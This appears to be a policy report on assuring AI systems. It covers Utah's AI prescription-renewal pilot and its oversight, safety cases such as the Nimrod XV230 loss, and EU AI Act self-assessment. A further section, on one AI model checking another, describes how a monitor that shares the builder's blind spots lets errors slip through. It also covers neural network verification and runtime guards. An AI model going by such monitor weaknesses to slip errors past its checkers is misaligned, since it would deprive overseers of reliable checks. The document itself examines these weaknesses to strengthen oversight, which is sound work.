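When a reviewer wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises the figure from 91% to 97%. The second doctor saw only cases that the first had not approved, so the extra review could only raise the figure. A fairer test would also have sent some of the approved renewals to a second doctor. Even on the 97% figure, both doctors declined to approve 3% of the recommended renewals on the information available, which would be 300 in every 10,000 once nobody checked in advance.

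The state also had Doctronic's analyses of the disagreements, which rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk" in the first three months. These ratings are more informative than the agreement rate, because a disagreement over whether a patient needs a recent blood test is much less serious than one over a dangerous drug combination. However, the ratings also come from the company.

### What agreement shows about harm

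High agreement between the software and doctors is evidence that the software interprets the information it has much as a doctor would. That would rule out some failures, such as ignoring a side effect the patient has just described. But agreement does little to show whether the software and the doctor are both missing a relevant fact.

The reviewers judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last check-up and the patient does not know. The AI asks whether anything has changed, the patient says no, and the AI recommends renewing a drug that is no longer safe at that dose. A doctor who reads the same answers agrees, and the case counts as a success.

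The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but does not reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses, a pregnancy, or a hospital note saying that a doctor has stopped the drug. It also acknowledges that such information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can at least measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients who come in for a renewal sometimes mention a headache or rash, and a clinician then works out whether the drug is responsible.

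The office considered requiring patients to give access to their health records or accept a free video appointment before a renewal. It recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to do one or the other and record the reasons given by those who decline. Its main reason was that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the list's inclusion of metformin and statins, since the memorandum elsewhere mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins.

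Doctors who see a recommendation first may also be inclined to accept it. The American College of Physicians (2026) raised this concern in a letter to Utah's medical licensing board and argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the software is safe to use independently. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses clinically significant problems.

To measure harm, researchers would have to follow patients for months and compare their hospital admissions and side effects with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way. Three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is reassuring about sudden, obvious harm, but a patient whose kidneys slowly get worse on an old prescription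 may never connect the damage with the renewal.

### The 99.2% from urgent care

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that the data impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. Both of Doctronic's founders co-authored the study.

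In urgent care, a clinician decides what to do about a new complaint, such as a sore throat, while the decision to renew a prescription depends on how a patient has fared on a drug over months or years. The software might do well in urgent care and still fail to notice that a treatment has stopped being suitable.

The 99.2% agreement on treatment is also weaker evidence than it looks. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so about 95 of the 500 patients got a different diagnosis, yet only four treatment plans failed to match. In at least 91 cases, then, the AI and the clinician disagreed about the most likely diagnosis but their plans still counted as aligned. This could be reasonable, since many minor illnesses call for the same rest and painkillers, but it makes agreement on treatment an easy test to pass.

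When doctors reviewed real renewals, they agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations. Neither set of figures measures safety, so neither supports co-founder Adam Oskowitz's claim to Politico that the AI was "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

### Who checks Doctronic

The AI policy office has more power over Doctronic than most regulators in the earlier cases had over the companies they supervised. It can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. It receives monthly reports on approvals, denials, agreement rates and complaints, along with excerpts from a random sample of cases. Before the launch, it had Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists review the drug list, and it removed several drugs on their advice. An outside team also tested the system by attacking it and found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

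The office is not fully independent, because the law requires it to foster innovation as well as protect the public. It also relies on Doctronic for most of its information about the pilot. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (March 2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford criticised the lack of plans to evaluate the pilot independently or share the findings publicly. The state has since partly addressed her criticism by publishing results and, by about August, starting an independent review.

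The contract provided for sharing performance results with the state medical board, but the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in a letter of 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, look for side effects and ask whether the drug still works. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle replied that the company was taking part in the process as designed, with a doctor overseeing every prescription in the first phase (Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026)).

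The state refused the next day. It said doctors had reviewed the pilot before launch and were still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory, and objected that members had written the letter outside a public meeting. The board addressed that objection in May by ratifying the letter unanimously in open session, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

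The state's answer was good for the first phase, but the board worried mainly about what comes after it. In May, after public criticism from members of the medical and pharmacy boards, the office proposed taking flecainide off the list. It also proposed that the software screen patients on certain blood thinners for signs of bleeding before each renewal, and that those patients see a doctor after about 90 days. The experts who reviewed the list before launch had left these drugs on it, which suggests that the state would have benefited from consulting the board earlier.

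The FDA declined to comment in January, saying the matter was outside its purview. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That leaves a gap in oversight, because the federal exemption for decision-support software assumes that a professional reviews each recommendation, and the pilot's later phases drop that review. Utah can waive only its own rules, so the FDA could still intervene. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the agency, told Politico that it might defer to the state, as it has with medical marijuana, or eventually require the technology to comply with federal rules.

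### The case for access

The state's best argument is that many patients do not have a doctor who knows them. The policy office cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Without an AI renewal, someone who has run out of blood pressure pills and faces a wait of several weeks may have to go without medicine. The office also notes that doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. It adds that Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber.

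These comparisons are fair up to a point, but the office itself concedes that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know their history. An emergency refill is also meant to last only until the patient can reach a doctor, whereas the AI can renew a prescription for 90 days.

The state and the company both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions, and cost accounts for part of that. Easier renewals could therefore prevent far fewer than 125,000 deaths, and nobody has yet shown that the pilot prevents any. Three months into the pilot, the office said it had no robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. Doctors also still approve every renewal, so the pilot does not yet relieve them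 of that work.

### Injury and insurance

The contract preserves the legal remedies of anyone the AI harms and requires Doctronic to cover claims against the state agencies involved. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, but the contract does not require the company to carry insurance.

The company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied any doctor–patient relationship. They capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Six monthly renewals of one drug cost $24 at $4 each, so the cap would be $200 for most patients. In May the policy office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. The proposal was sensible, but it came about five months after the first patients could have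 accepted those terms.

The state also agreed not to discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to rely on the AI and be named as the prescriber. It exempted the software from a telehealth rule on keeping medical records and making them available to patients. Doctronic must log every decision for review, but an injured patient may have to obtain that log to prove what went wrong. Mello considers the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries.

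### More drugs, more companies

Mello also warned of scope creep, in which a company makes significant changes to a system after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic hopes to add more drugs once it has shown the system to be safe, possibly including injectable diabetes drugs. Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors had found some of its escalations too cautious. The policy office has said it is not rushing to make the system less cautious.

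The contract gives some protection by requiring the office's written approval for any drug outside the list. But Doctronic plans to retrain the AI on clinical outcomes, and the contract does not restart the count of 250 patients when it does. Doctors could therefore approve one version in the first phase while patients later rely on another. A predetermined change control plan, like those the FDA accepts for devices, would at least specify the tests each new version has to pass.

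In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) reported in October that Utah had pilots with Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Arizona, Delaware and Texas also have sandbox programmes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

As pilots multiply, a state that negotiates each contract separately could hold similar systems to different standards. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed in *Health Affairs* that clinical AI be licensed under common standards for when it is ready to practise. He compares this with the standards medicine adopted to protect patients from doctors with uneven training. A shared test would let outsiders compare companies, and a regulator could withdraw an AI's licence as it can a doctor's.

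An examination would prove less about software than it does about a doctor. Examiners can test a sample of a doctor's knowledge because people who answer hard questions correctly seldom fail easy ones, but software may fail in ways that no human candidate would. A doctor also remains much the same after the examination, whereas a company can change its software. A licence for software would therefore have to specify the version it covers and how much the company may change before the system has to qualify again.

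## Safety cases: arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator or another assessor reviews it. A safety case for prescribing software, for example, would have to give reasons to expect the software to keep behaving as it did in the cases an examination sampled.

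The method spread in Britain because detailed safety rules could not keep up with technology. According to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, authorities used to write a specific rule after each kind of accident. A 1965 law already required safety cases for nuclear sites. In 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. The inquiry led to regulations in 1992 that required safety cases for offshore installations. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, wanted operators to use safety cases to demonstrate safety to themselves as well as to the regulator.

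### A small safety case for a driverless shuttle

Suppose a hospital wants a driverless shuttle to carry patients from the car park to the entrance at 18 km/h. The shuttle company's main claim is that the shuttle is acceptably safe on this route in daylight, without snow or fog. It divides this claim by hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, hitting a car or throwing a passenger to the floor. For pedestrians, the company claims that the shuttle will stop before reaching anyone who stands in its path at least 10 metres ahead. This claim depends on three smaller ones, each with its own evidence and assumption.

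| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects a person 10 metres ahead | 500 trial crossings | People on the route resemble those in the trials |
| The brakes engage within half a second | Timed tests of the computer and brakes | The computer is no slower in service |
| The shuttle then stops within 5 metres | 40 test stops from 18 km/h | The road grips as well as the test track |

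At 18 km/h the shuttle covers 5 metres a second. It travels 2.5 metres before the brakes engage and another 5 metres while braking, so it stops with 2.5 metres to spare.

In October wet leaves cover the road, and the shuttle brakes at only 1 m/s² instead of 2.5 m/s². It needs 15 metres to stop, so it hits a person 10 metres ahead at about 11 km/h. The test results are still correct, and the claims about detection and reaction time are still true. The argument fails because it depends on all three claims, and the third is true only when the road has more grip. More stops on the dry test track would not have revealed the problem.

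A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. The evidence may be wrong, for example because someone misread the stopwatch. A counterexample may show that a claim is false, such as a person in a reflective coat whom the software misses. Or the evidence may be sound but not support the claim, as happened with the braking tests because of the leaves.

A reviewer who had asked about slippery roads could have found this defeater before the shuttle carried passengers. The company could then have swept the road, suspended the service in bad conditions or lowered the speed. At 14.4 km/h the shuttle would need exactly 10 metres to stop on the leaves, so a safe speed limit would have to be below 14.4 km/h.

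### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The accident did not involve autonomous software or machine learning. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed through a valve during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and leaked into a compartment containing a pipe that carried very hot air. The Military Aviation Authority notes that the valve and the pipe both worked as designed, and that there was no technical failure. Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) nevertheless calls the loss "a pure technical failure". The design itself was unsafe, so the two descriptions are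 compatible if he meant that no enemy shot the aircraft down and the authority meant that no part broke.

The Nimrod's safety case, compiled between 2001 and 2005, was the best opportunity to notice this, but it contained basic errors about the aircraft, which the Military Aviation Authority's manual lists.

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| The compartment had a fire detection and suppression system | It had neither |
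| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings had leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

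If the figure of one leak per million hours applied to a whole aircraft, it would have taken about 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night to produce 30 leaks in a year. The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have corrected such mistakes, but few at their base knew the safety case existed.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared most of the Nimrod safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team finished it. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air pipe, was among them. BAE did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's team later rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without having read any of its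 reports.

All of them assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but part of it predated changes to the aircraft and its use. BAE's predecessor had extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and fitted permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989, and the RAF had used the fleet more heavily since the late 1990s. As with a robotaxi after a software update, the earlier record did not automatically apply to the changed aircraft.

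The review held all three organisations responsible and significantly criticised eight people who had worked on the safety case. It recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that their authors would stop assuming the aircraft were safe, and keeping one concise risk case for each type of aircraft throughout its life. It also recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write the risk case themselves instead of paying a contractor, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

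The review had called for an independent airworthiness body, and Britain then set up the Military Aviation Authority. The authority kept the name "safety case", using it in the title of its manual. Despite better instructions, its own audits later found that people still poorly understood how to develop and use safety cases, especially when the armed forces were buying new aircraft.

### Additions for autonomous and learned systems

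The Nimrod safety case contained factual errors that its developers could have caught by walking around the aircraft. But the safety of a learned system may depend on which situations its training data left out, and newer methods are meant to make developers look for these gaps.

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers autonomous products such as driverless vehicles. Its main author was Phil Koopman, who warned that averages can hide unusual robotaxi failures. The standard requires a safety case but sets no maximum crash rate. Its long lists of things to consider include odd road users, failing sensors, bad maintenance and changes in the environment. A prompt about road surfaces might well have made the shuttle company think of leaves. Companies must also attach measurements to their claims and track them in service. If the shuttle ever takes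 more than 5 metres to brake, one of the company's claims is false, and the company has to respond even if nobody was hurt. This approach would suit faults like Waymo's cars passing school buses, which did not appear in crash statistics. However, long lists also invite the box-ticking that ruined the Nimrod's safety case.

AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. It has six stages:

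1. Define what the component does and which hazards it could contribute to. The shuttle's detector could miss a pedestrian.
2. Turn this into a requirement, such as detecting people at 10 metres.
3. Show that the data suit the requirement. At a hospital, they need plenty of people in wheelchairs and on crutches.
4. Justify how the developers trained the model.
5. Test it on data that the developers have not seen.
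6. Check it in the actual shuttle, whose camera may sit lower than the one that took the training pictures.

Applying AMLAS would probably reveal a detector that misses wheelchairs. The hazard from leaves involves the brakes, which use no machine learning, so AMLAS would miss it and someone would have to find it by analysing the whole shuttle.

ISO/PAS 8800, published by the International Organization for Standardization in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. Older automotive standards dealt mainly with broken parts and with functions that are inadequate even when nothing breaks. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both concerns to AI and calls for an assurance argument covering data, training and operation. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, still described it as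 emerging. One of the 18 practitioners they interviewed designs driver-assistance software and aims for one failure in 100 million hours. By the zero-failure bound, confirming that rate would take 300 million hours of testing without a failure, so most of the support has to come from other evidence.

Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International proposed Assurance 2.0 in 2020 as a stricter way of reasoning about any critical system. They want an argument so well supported that no credible new information would change the decision. Whoever writes the argument must search for reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, and record how they dealt with each one, so that a reviewer can see the doubts as well as the conclusion.

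Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose the company claims that the shuttle stops within 5 metres all year round. The shuttle might pass a braking test on a dry track 99% of the time if the claim is true and 98% of the time if it is false. A pass would multiply the odds in favour of the claim by 99/98, or about 1.01, which is almost no evidence. On wet leaves the chances might be 95% and 5%, so a pass would multiply the odds by 19 and raise a reviewer's confidence from 50% to 95%. The company would see a pass in both cases, and many passes on a dry track would look more impressive than one on wet leaves.

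These methods make it more likely that someone will ask about the leaves, and they record the answer, but none of them guarantees that anyone will think to ask.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent major accidents. Britain has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since it introduced offshore safety cases in 1992. But if such a disaster would have happened once every 30 years on average without safety cases, there would be about a one-in-three chance of having none in the 34 years to 2026. Britain also moved offshore safety to a different regulator at about the same time, so even a clear improvement would have had more than one possible cause.

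Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, complained in 2011 that advocates of safety cases had hardly evaluated them. She has also studied SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that controls the design, materials and maintenance of submarines through detailed requirements and frequent audits. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, when the programme began. It has lost one since, which SUBSAFE had not certified. That record is better than any demonstrated under a safety-case regime, but it comes from one navy with great control over its suppliers. A city probably couldn't control its robotaxi companies this closely.

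Leveson's main objection was confirmation bias. Engineers asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, whereas a hazard analyst is supposed to look for ways it could kill someone. Haddon-Cave made a similar criticism when he called military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies". He also warned about goal-structured notation, a popular kind of diagram with the desired conclusion at the top and the supporting claims below it. He had seen some that were yards long, and thought their complexity gave false comfort.

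The Nimrod case fits this objection, but bias cannot be the whole explanation. BAE's reports showed that the work was incomplete, and a reader who counted the open hazards would have known that something was wrong. Nobody with the power to stop the sign-off read them carefully enough. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose work the Military Aviation Authority summarises, warned that organisations often find people who can write a safety case but overlook the skill of criticising one.

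Psychologists have found confirmation bias in many kinds of reasoning but have seldom tested it on safety engineers at work, so it is unclear how much recording defeaters reduces it. An author who expects the shuttle to be safe may list only weak objections and dismiss them easily, so it would be better to pay someone else to attack the argument. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that safety cases were worth keeping, and called them "invaluable" when used properly. They are also useful for autonomous systems because detailed rules hardly exist yet and test miles provide little evidence about rare conditions. A written argument at least gives an outsider specific assumptions to question, provided the company lets the outsider read it.

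### Who reviews the argument?

QinetiQ was independent of the Nimrod's builders, but this achieved nothing because it did not read the reports. The opposite problem arises when a company's own staff know the system well but have reasons to approve it. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, defines independent reviewers as those who form their own technical view, report to different managers from the developer's, and have a budget the developer does not control.

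European law requires none of this for most AI in critical infrastructure. The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic, the supply of electricity, gas or water, or certain other infrastructure. Before selling such a system or putting it into service, the provider, usually its developer, must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's text of *Article 43* specifies "internal control" for points 2 to 8 of the Act's list of high-risk uses, without a notified body (an authorised outside assessor). Critical infrastructure is among these uses, as the unofficial guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* confirms.

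Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then checks that its development process matches the documentation (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*). This gives the provider more control than the FAA's delegation gave Boeing, because no authority has to approve the plan or the result beforehand. Medical devices and other products under existing EU safety law follow that law's procedure, which can involve a notified body.

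These duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and national assessment arrangements. The recitals also describe changes to Article 43, but these concern products under sectoral law, and the recitals mention no new outside assessor for infrastructure.

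The same law narrows the definition of a safety component. Whether software has a safety function now depends on the purpose its provider gives it, and software meant only for efficiency, automation or performance optimisation does not count. A company could describe software that moves electricity demand to cheaper hours as optimisation, even though many buildings responding at once might disturb the grid's voltage. Whether such software escapes the definition will depend largely on how strictly authorities read the provider's description.

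There are practical reasons for self-assessment. Developers know their systems best, there may not be enough qualified assessors, and an assessor who signs reports without reading them adds only cost. Article 43 allows the Commission to bring in notified bodies for infrastructure later, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether those bodies have the capacity. But the Commission will have no experience of how the duties work in practice until after December 2027.

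### When one model checks another

Even a reviewer who meets all three of IEEE 1012's conditions for independence may not be independent if developer and reviewer both use AI, and an organisation chart would not show this. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that two separate organisations can license the same model, or models trained on much the same data, and so overlook the same things.

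The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let b be the chance that the builder makes an error in a given situation, and t the chance that the tester misses it. If the two were independent, the share of situations with an undetected error would be the average of b times the average of t. In fact it is

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t,

where the covariance is positive if the builder and the tester tend to have trouble with the same situations.

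Suppose one AI system answers 10,000 questions about hazards for a safety case, and another checks the answers. The first gets 1% of the 9,000 ordinary questions wrong and 30% of the 1,000 unusual ones, such as those about wet leaves, for a total of 390 errors. The checker misses 5% of the errors on ordinary questions and 80% of those on unusual ones, so about 245 errors remain. A regulator who had tested the checker on errors planted evenly across all the questions would have measured a miss rate of 12.5% and expected about 49 errors to remain, a fifth of the actual number.

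Ghanem proposes measuring this ratio directly, by comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own errors with how often it misses errors planted independently. A ratio of 1 means the checker and the builder fail independently. The measurement would need repeating after every update to either model.

There is some evidence that different AI models make the same mistakes. Ghanem describes an experiment in which five AI coding agents, using 23 models between them, wrote 48 versions of the same program. Many versions failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Letting three versions vote reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, but in another experiment variety brought less than half the improvement that independence would have. Both experiments are reported in preprints and concern ordinary programs. Ghanem, who writes about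 software security, hypothesizes that building, defending and testing all fail together when they rely on similar models. Nobody has shown that this happens when AI reviews safety cases for infrastructure, though the mechanism would apply there too.

Software engineers knew long before language models that people also make the same mistakes as one another. Ghanem replies that a human reviewer's mistakes probably overlap less with a model's than another model's would. This advantage can disappear if the reviewer reads the model's verdict first, as doctors in the Utah trial did. He suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's.

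Conventional analysis tools and formal proofs do not share a language model's tendencies, so they can independently check the properties they cover. They cannot reveal that an important property is missing from the specification. For example, a proof that the shuttle always brakes within half a second of detecting a person would still be correct when the shuttle slid on the leaves, because the proof does not cover stopping distance.

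## Mathematical proof, and what outsiders can establish about a learned controller

Engineers cannot check a learned controller line by line as they would a conventional program, but researchers have proved some properties of small learned controllers. Much of this work uses ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It takes seven measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

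Its developers first calculated the advice from a mathematical model of encounters, without machine learning, and stored it in a lookup table. The table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it in less than 3 megabytes.

Anyone can look up an entry in a table, but a network also gives advice for every situation between the entries. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If all of them succeeded, the zero-failure bound would limit the failure rate to about one in 500,000 similar encounters, but the simulations could not show that no dangerous input exists. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore used formal verification in *Reluplex*. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated property for every permitted input.

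### Splitting a network into cases

Each ACAS Xu network contains 300 rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and calculates

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. A quick method bounds each unit separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because it allows both units to reach 1 together, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

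Splitting on the sign of x gives the exact answer. If x is zero or more, the second unit gives 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit gives 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every permitted x, so the proof is complete.

Each unit in the network either passes its input on or blocks it, so two units have up to four combinations and 300 units have up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. A computer can check one combination quickly, because the network then only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, but no computer could check that many. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem of verifying such networks is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every network.

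But many combinations of cases cannot occur. In the tiny network, a positive x determines which case applies to each unit. Reluplex, the researchers' program, searches for an input that breaks the property. It temporarily lets a unit's input and output disagree, repairs the disagreements one at a time, and splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. Once it had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined the cases for the rest. Any input that breaks the property is a counterexample, and if the search rules out every case, the property holds.

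| Situation | Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" always scores well enough | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Similar | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| Other aircraft straight ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all |
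| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | False |

Reluplex also proved three more properties, each on one network. The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours in total.

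Katz and colleagues accepted the 35 failures in the second row because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The proof could not show whether the networks or the property was wrong, so someone had to decide. The failure in the last row confirmed an error that had already appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

None of the ten properties states that the aircraft will avoid a collision. To prove that it will, researchers would have to combine the networks with a model of how aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

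### Larger networks, narrower questions

Researchers now compare their verification tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in the sixth (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in the seventh (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 benchmarks still included the ACAS Xu networks, along with far larger image classifiers such as VGG-16. A network's inclusion shows that researchers try to verify it, but not how often their tools succeed. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines both steps of the small example. It calculates bounds for the whole network that are much tighter than the simple ones above, and where they are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases.

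The difficulty of a proof depends on the range of inputs it covers as well as the size of the network. Katz and colleagues took one ACAS Xu network and one input, and asked whether the advice could change if every measurement shifted slightly. The proof took 6 seconds for shifts of up to 0.01 on the network's input scale, and about four hours for shifts of up to 0.1. In a similar example from the competition's rules, the question is whether a small change to one picture can change its label. A proof about one photograph of a pedestrian does not cover other photographs, and nobody knows how to define mathematically what all pictures of pedestrians have in common.

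The tools can also be wrong. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one, but they generally don't know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the one that calls a property false has to supply a counterexample, so a false proof could go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while the computers that run the networks round their results. Katz and colleagues had this problem and did not claim that their proofs were immune to rounding errors. In 2026 the organisers tightened their rules on rounding because, under the old rules, one tool could in principle have proved a property and another refuted it, and both could have counted as correct.

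Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification as out of reach for realistic systems with learned parts, and recommends protecting them while they run.

### A simple guard over a complex controller

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected the impending crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified guard overrides a complex controller when necessary.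 Auto GCAS is conventional automation and overrode a person, but a guard can override a neural network in the same way.

The guard consists of a monitor, which watches the system and the commands it receives, and a backup controller that takes over before the system becomes unsafe. Engineers have to verify only the guard, so their task does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and they don't have to repeat it when a company retrains that controller. This would avoid part of the difficulty with software updates in the robotaxi and hospital cases. An outsider could also check the guard without seeing the company's model. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guard should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace that confidence.

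A guard has to act while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid the wall. For the hospital shuttle described earlier to be able to stop within 10 metres, a guard could allow about 21 km/h on a dry road but would have to keep the speed below 14.4 km/h on wet leaves. If the engineers assumed a dry road, the guard would let the shuttle go too fast on the leaves.

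The guard also needs the positions of obstacles. If it gets them from the same learned detector as the main controller, both will miss the same pedestrian. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the idea of a guard from control to perception, where a safety component and the machine-learning component work together.

The main weakness of runtime assurance is that some systems have no safe state to fall back on. A car can usually stop and an aeroplane can circle, but even stopping can cause problems, as when Waymo's cars blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applied a guard to a neural controller for an artificial pancreas, which supplies insulin to people with diabetes. Stopping the pump does not remove insulin that the patient has already received. On a power grid, disconnecting a plant protects it but can endanger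 neighbouring plants, as it did in Spain. If every available action is dangerous, the guard cannot switch to a safe one, so engineers need evidence about the main controller itself.

Engineers may not have to verify the backup controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance proof of the backup's safety with checks during operation. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. The backup can therefore be a neural network too, but the checks still depend on accurately predicting how the aircraft will move.

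### The three parts of Guaranteed Safe AI

The ACAS Xu proofs concern a network's output, while the public cares about what happens to the aircraft. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of methods for proving things about outcomes. Each of them has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the shuttle, it would include how quickly the brakes slow it and how people walk.
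2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example that the shuttle never hits anyone.
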